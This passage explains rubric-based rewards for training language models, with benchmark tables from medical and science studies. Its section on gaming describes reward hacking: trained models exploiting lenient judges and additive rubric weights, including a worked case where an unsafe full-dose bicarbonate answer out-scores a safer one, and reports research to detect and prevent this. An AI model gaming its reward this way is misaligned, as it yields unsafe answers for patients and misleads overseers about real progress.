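
r = (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for questions in medicine and science. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric's seven criteria include using the formula, recommending about 150 units and explaining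 why the first dose is only partial.

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. The first was the formula above, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known mistake. For the second, they gave the judge the whole rubric and had it return a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better overall, though it is harder to see why an answer received a particular reward.

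They tested the second version on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. All the models started from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score, without reference or rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's score, with reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without references | 32.0 |
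| Rubrics that a model wrote from references | 35.9 |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8 |

References helped here too, adding 7.8 points when given to the judge and 3.9 when used to write the rubrics. Rubrics written by a model from references did about as well as those written by physicians, which makes the method much cheaper. Unlike in BLEUBERI, reinforcement learning did far better than supervised training on the reference answers.

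Part of this advantage may come from the test, because HealthBench grades answers with rubrics and so favours models trained on them. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results, so any consistent mistakes it made could go unnoticed. The method improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, but only by up to 7% relative to training on a judge's score alone.

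Rubrics can also work alongside verifiable rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites research in which combining verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### How models game rubrics

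A model can exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. In the bicarbonate example, an answer might apply the formula correctly and use the patient's data, but recommend the full 780 units at once. With the fixed weights, it should earn 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32. But the criterion for showing the calculation also requires the safer dose, and the one for describing the acidosis also requires a call for caution. A lenient judge that credits these half-met criteria would raise the reward to 0.51. A safer answer that recommends 150 units, explains why and warns of the danger, but omits the calculation, would earn only 0.49.

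Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that such leniency is common. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and had three leading models grade the same answers. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured how many all three other judges rejected:

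| Training judge | Medicine: rejected (%) | Science: rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39, rising to 65 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21 | 19 to 28 |

With the weaker judge, most of the model's apparent progress by the end of training was therefore not real. In medicine, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward kept rising. About 36% of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the specific claim.

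Using a better judge did not solve the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three leading models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On scales of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning, while only 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. With these weights, a model can gain reward by adding material, much as summarisers trained on ROUGE did by adding words. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is only correlational and suggest testing the explanation by changing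 the weights. In an earlier experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, removing the criteria about known mistakes made no difference to the HealthBench score, possibly because useful criteria of this kind are hard for models to write.

Researchers are now testing ways to detect and prevent this gaming. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the judge known biases so that they can see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. The paper measures reward hacking by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training.
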